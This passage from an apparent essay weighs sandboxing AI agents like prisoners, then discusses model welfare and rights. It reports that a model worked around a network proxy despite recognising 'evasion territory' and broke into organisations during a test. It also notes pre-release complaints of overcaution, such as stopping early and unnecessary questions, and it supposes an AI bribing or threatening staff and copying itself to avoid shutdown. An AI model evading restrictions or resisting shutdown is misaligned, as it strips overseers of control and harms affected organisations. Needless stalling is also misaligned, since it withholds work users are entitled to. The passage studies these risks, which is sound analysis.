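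Turchin guesses that containment could hold a system about as capable as ten people working together, and that one equal to more than a thousand people would break most of the defences. Both numbers are intuitions, as Turchin says of the lower one, and there is no agreed way to convert an AI's ability into a number of people. The general argument is stronger. A boundary that people design works only while the agent isn't much better than they are at finding its flaws, and OpenAI's agents have already found flaws that nobody knew about.

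Containment could also make the people who rely on it careless. Turchin compares this effect to helmets that encourage riders to go faster. Anthropic describes something similar as a benefit, because a tight perimeter lets it relax oversight of each action. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much it relaxes oversight and how well it has tested the perimeter.

Said shares the fear of very capable systems and wants security like a supermax prison's, partly because developers can't count on being able to shut an AI down later. It might bribe or threaten employees and copy itself before anyone saw the need to shut it down. A practical argument for containment is that even an unfinished sandbox blocks some harm, while it is hard to know what a nearly trustworthy model will do.

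The evidence supports the complaint that developers underuse containment. Anthropic sandboxes only some of its internal agents, and OpenAI ran hacking tests with a package service that could reach the internet. But Said's standard can't apply to every agent. Supermax conditions suit a hacking test of an unreleased model, but someone who wants a spreadsheet formatted would switch to a competitor rather than accept them. Turchin also expects competition between developers to prevent the most elaborate containment from being built.

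The prison comparison can also mislead by treating every agent as an adversary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release had more mundane complaints. They said that it stopped too early, asked unnecessary questions and sometimes told them to go to bed. When the model worked around a network proxy, its reasoning described a "legitimate data-retrieval task" and treated the restriction as a configuration mistake. More guards wouldn't help much with a misunderstanding like that, because the agent needs to know which obstacles are deliberate and have somebody it can ask.

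Yet in the same reasoning, the model wrote "this is getting into evasion territory" and carried on. Claude's belief that it was doing an exercise also did not reduce the harm to the organisations it broke into. The *Risk Report* considers hidden misalignment very improbable, but rates Anthropic's safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had it. It makes sense to assume good intentions when writing an agent's instructions, but not when building its sandbox.

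### Rights and the status of models

Prisoners have rights that limit what staff may do to them. The US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and the European Convention on Human Rights forbids inhuman or degrading treatment. Narrower rules limit searches. Lawyers' letters get special handling, and in England and Wales staff may scan a prisoner's body only on suspicion. Smugglers exploit some of these limits, but a prison can't abolish them for that reason. No such rules protect an AI agent, so a developer can inspect everything it reads and writes. That inspection can still intrude on users' privacy, since the transcripts may contain medical records or private letters.

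Whether AI systems have any moral status is disputed. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post, quotes Anthropic asking whether people should worry about "the potential consciousness and experiences of the models themselves". Anthropic already had sections on model welfare in a system card in 2025, and Mowshowitz notes that the card for Mythos 5.2 also has a welfare assessment. These assessments show that the company takes the question seriously, but they don't settle it.

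If models turned out to have experiences that matter morally, several of the developer's main advantages would become ethically awkward to use. No court would let a warden reshape a prisoner's character by trial and error, wipe his memory every evening, or make him relive the same night a thousand times with a different false story each time. Keeping a password out of a sandbox would not raise this problem.
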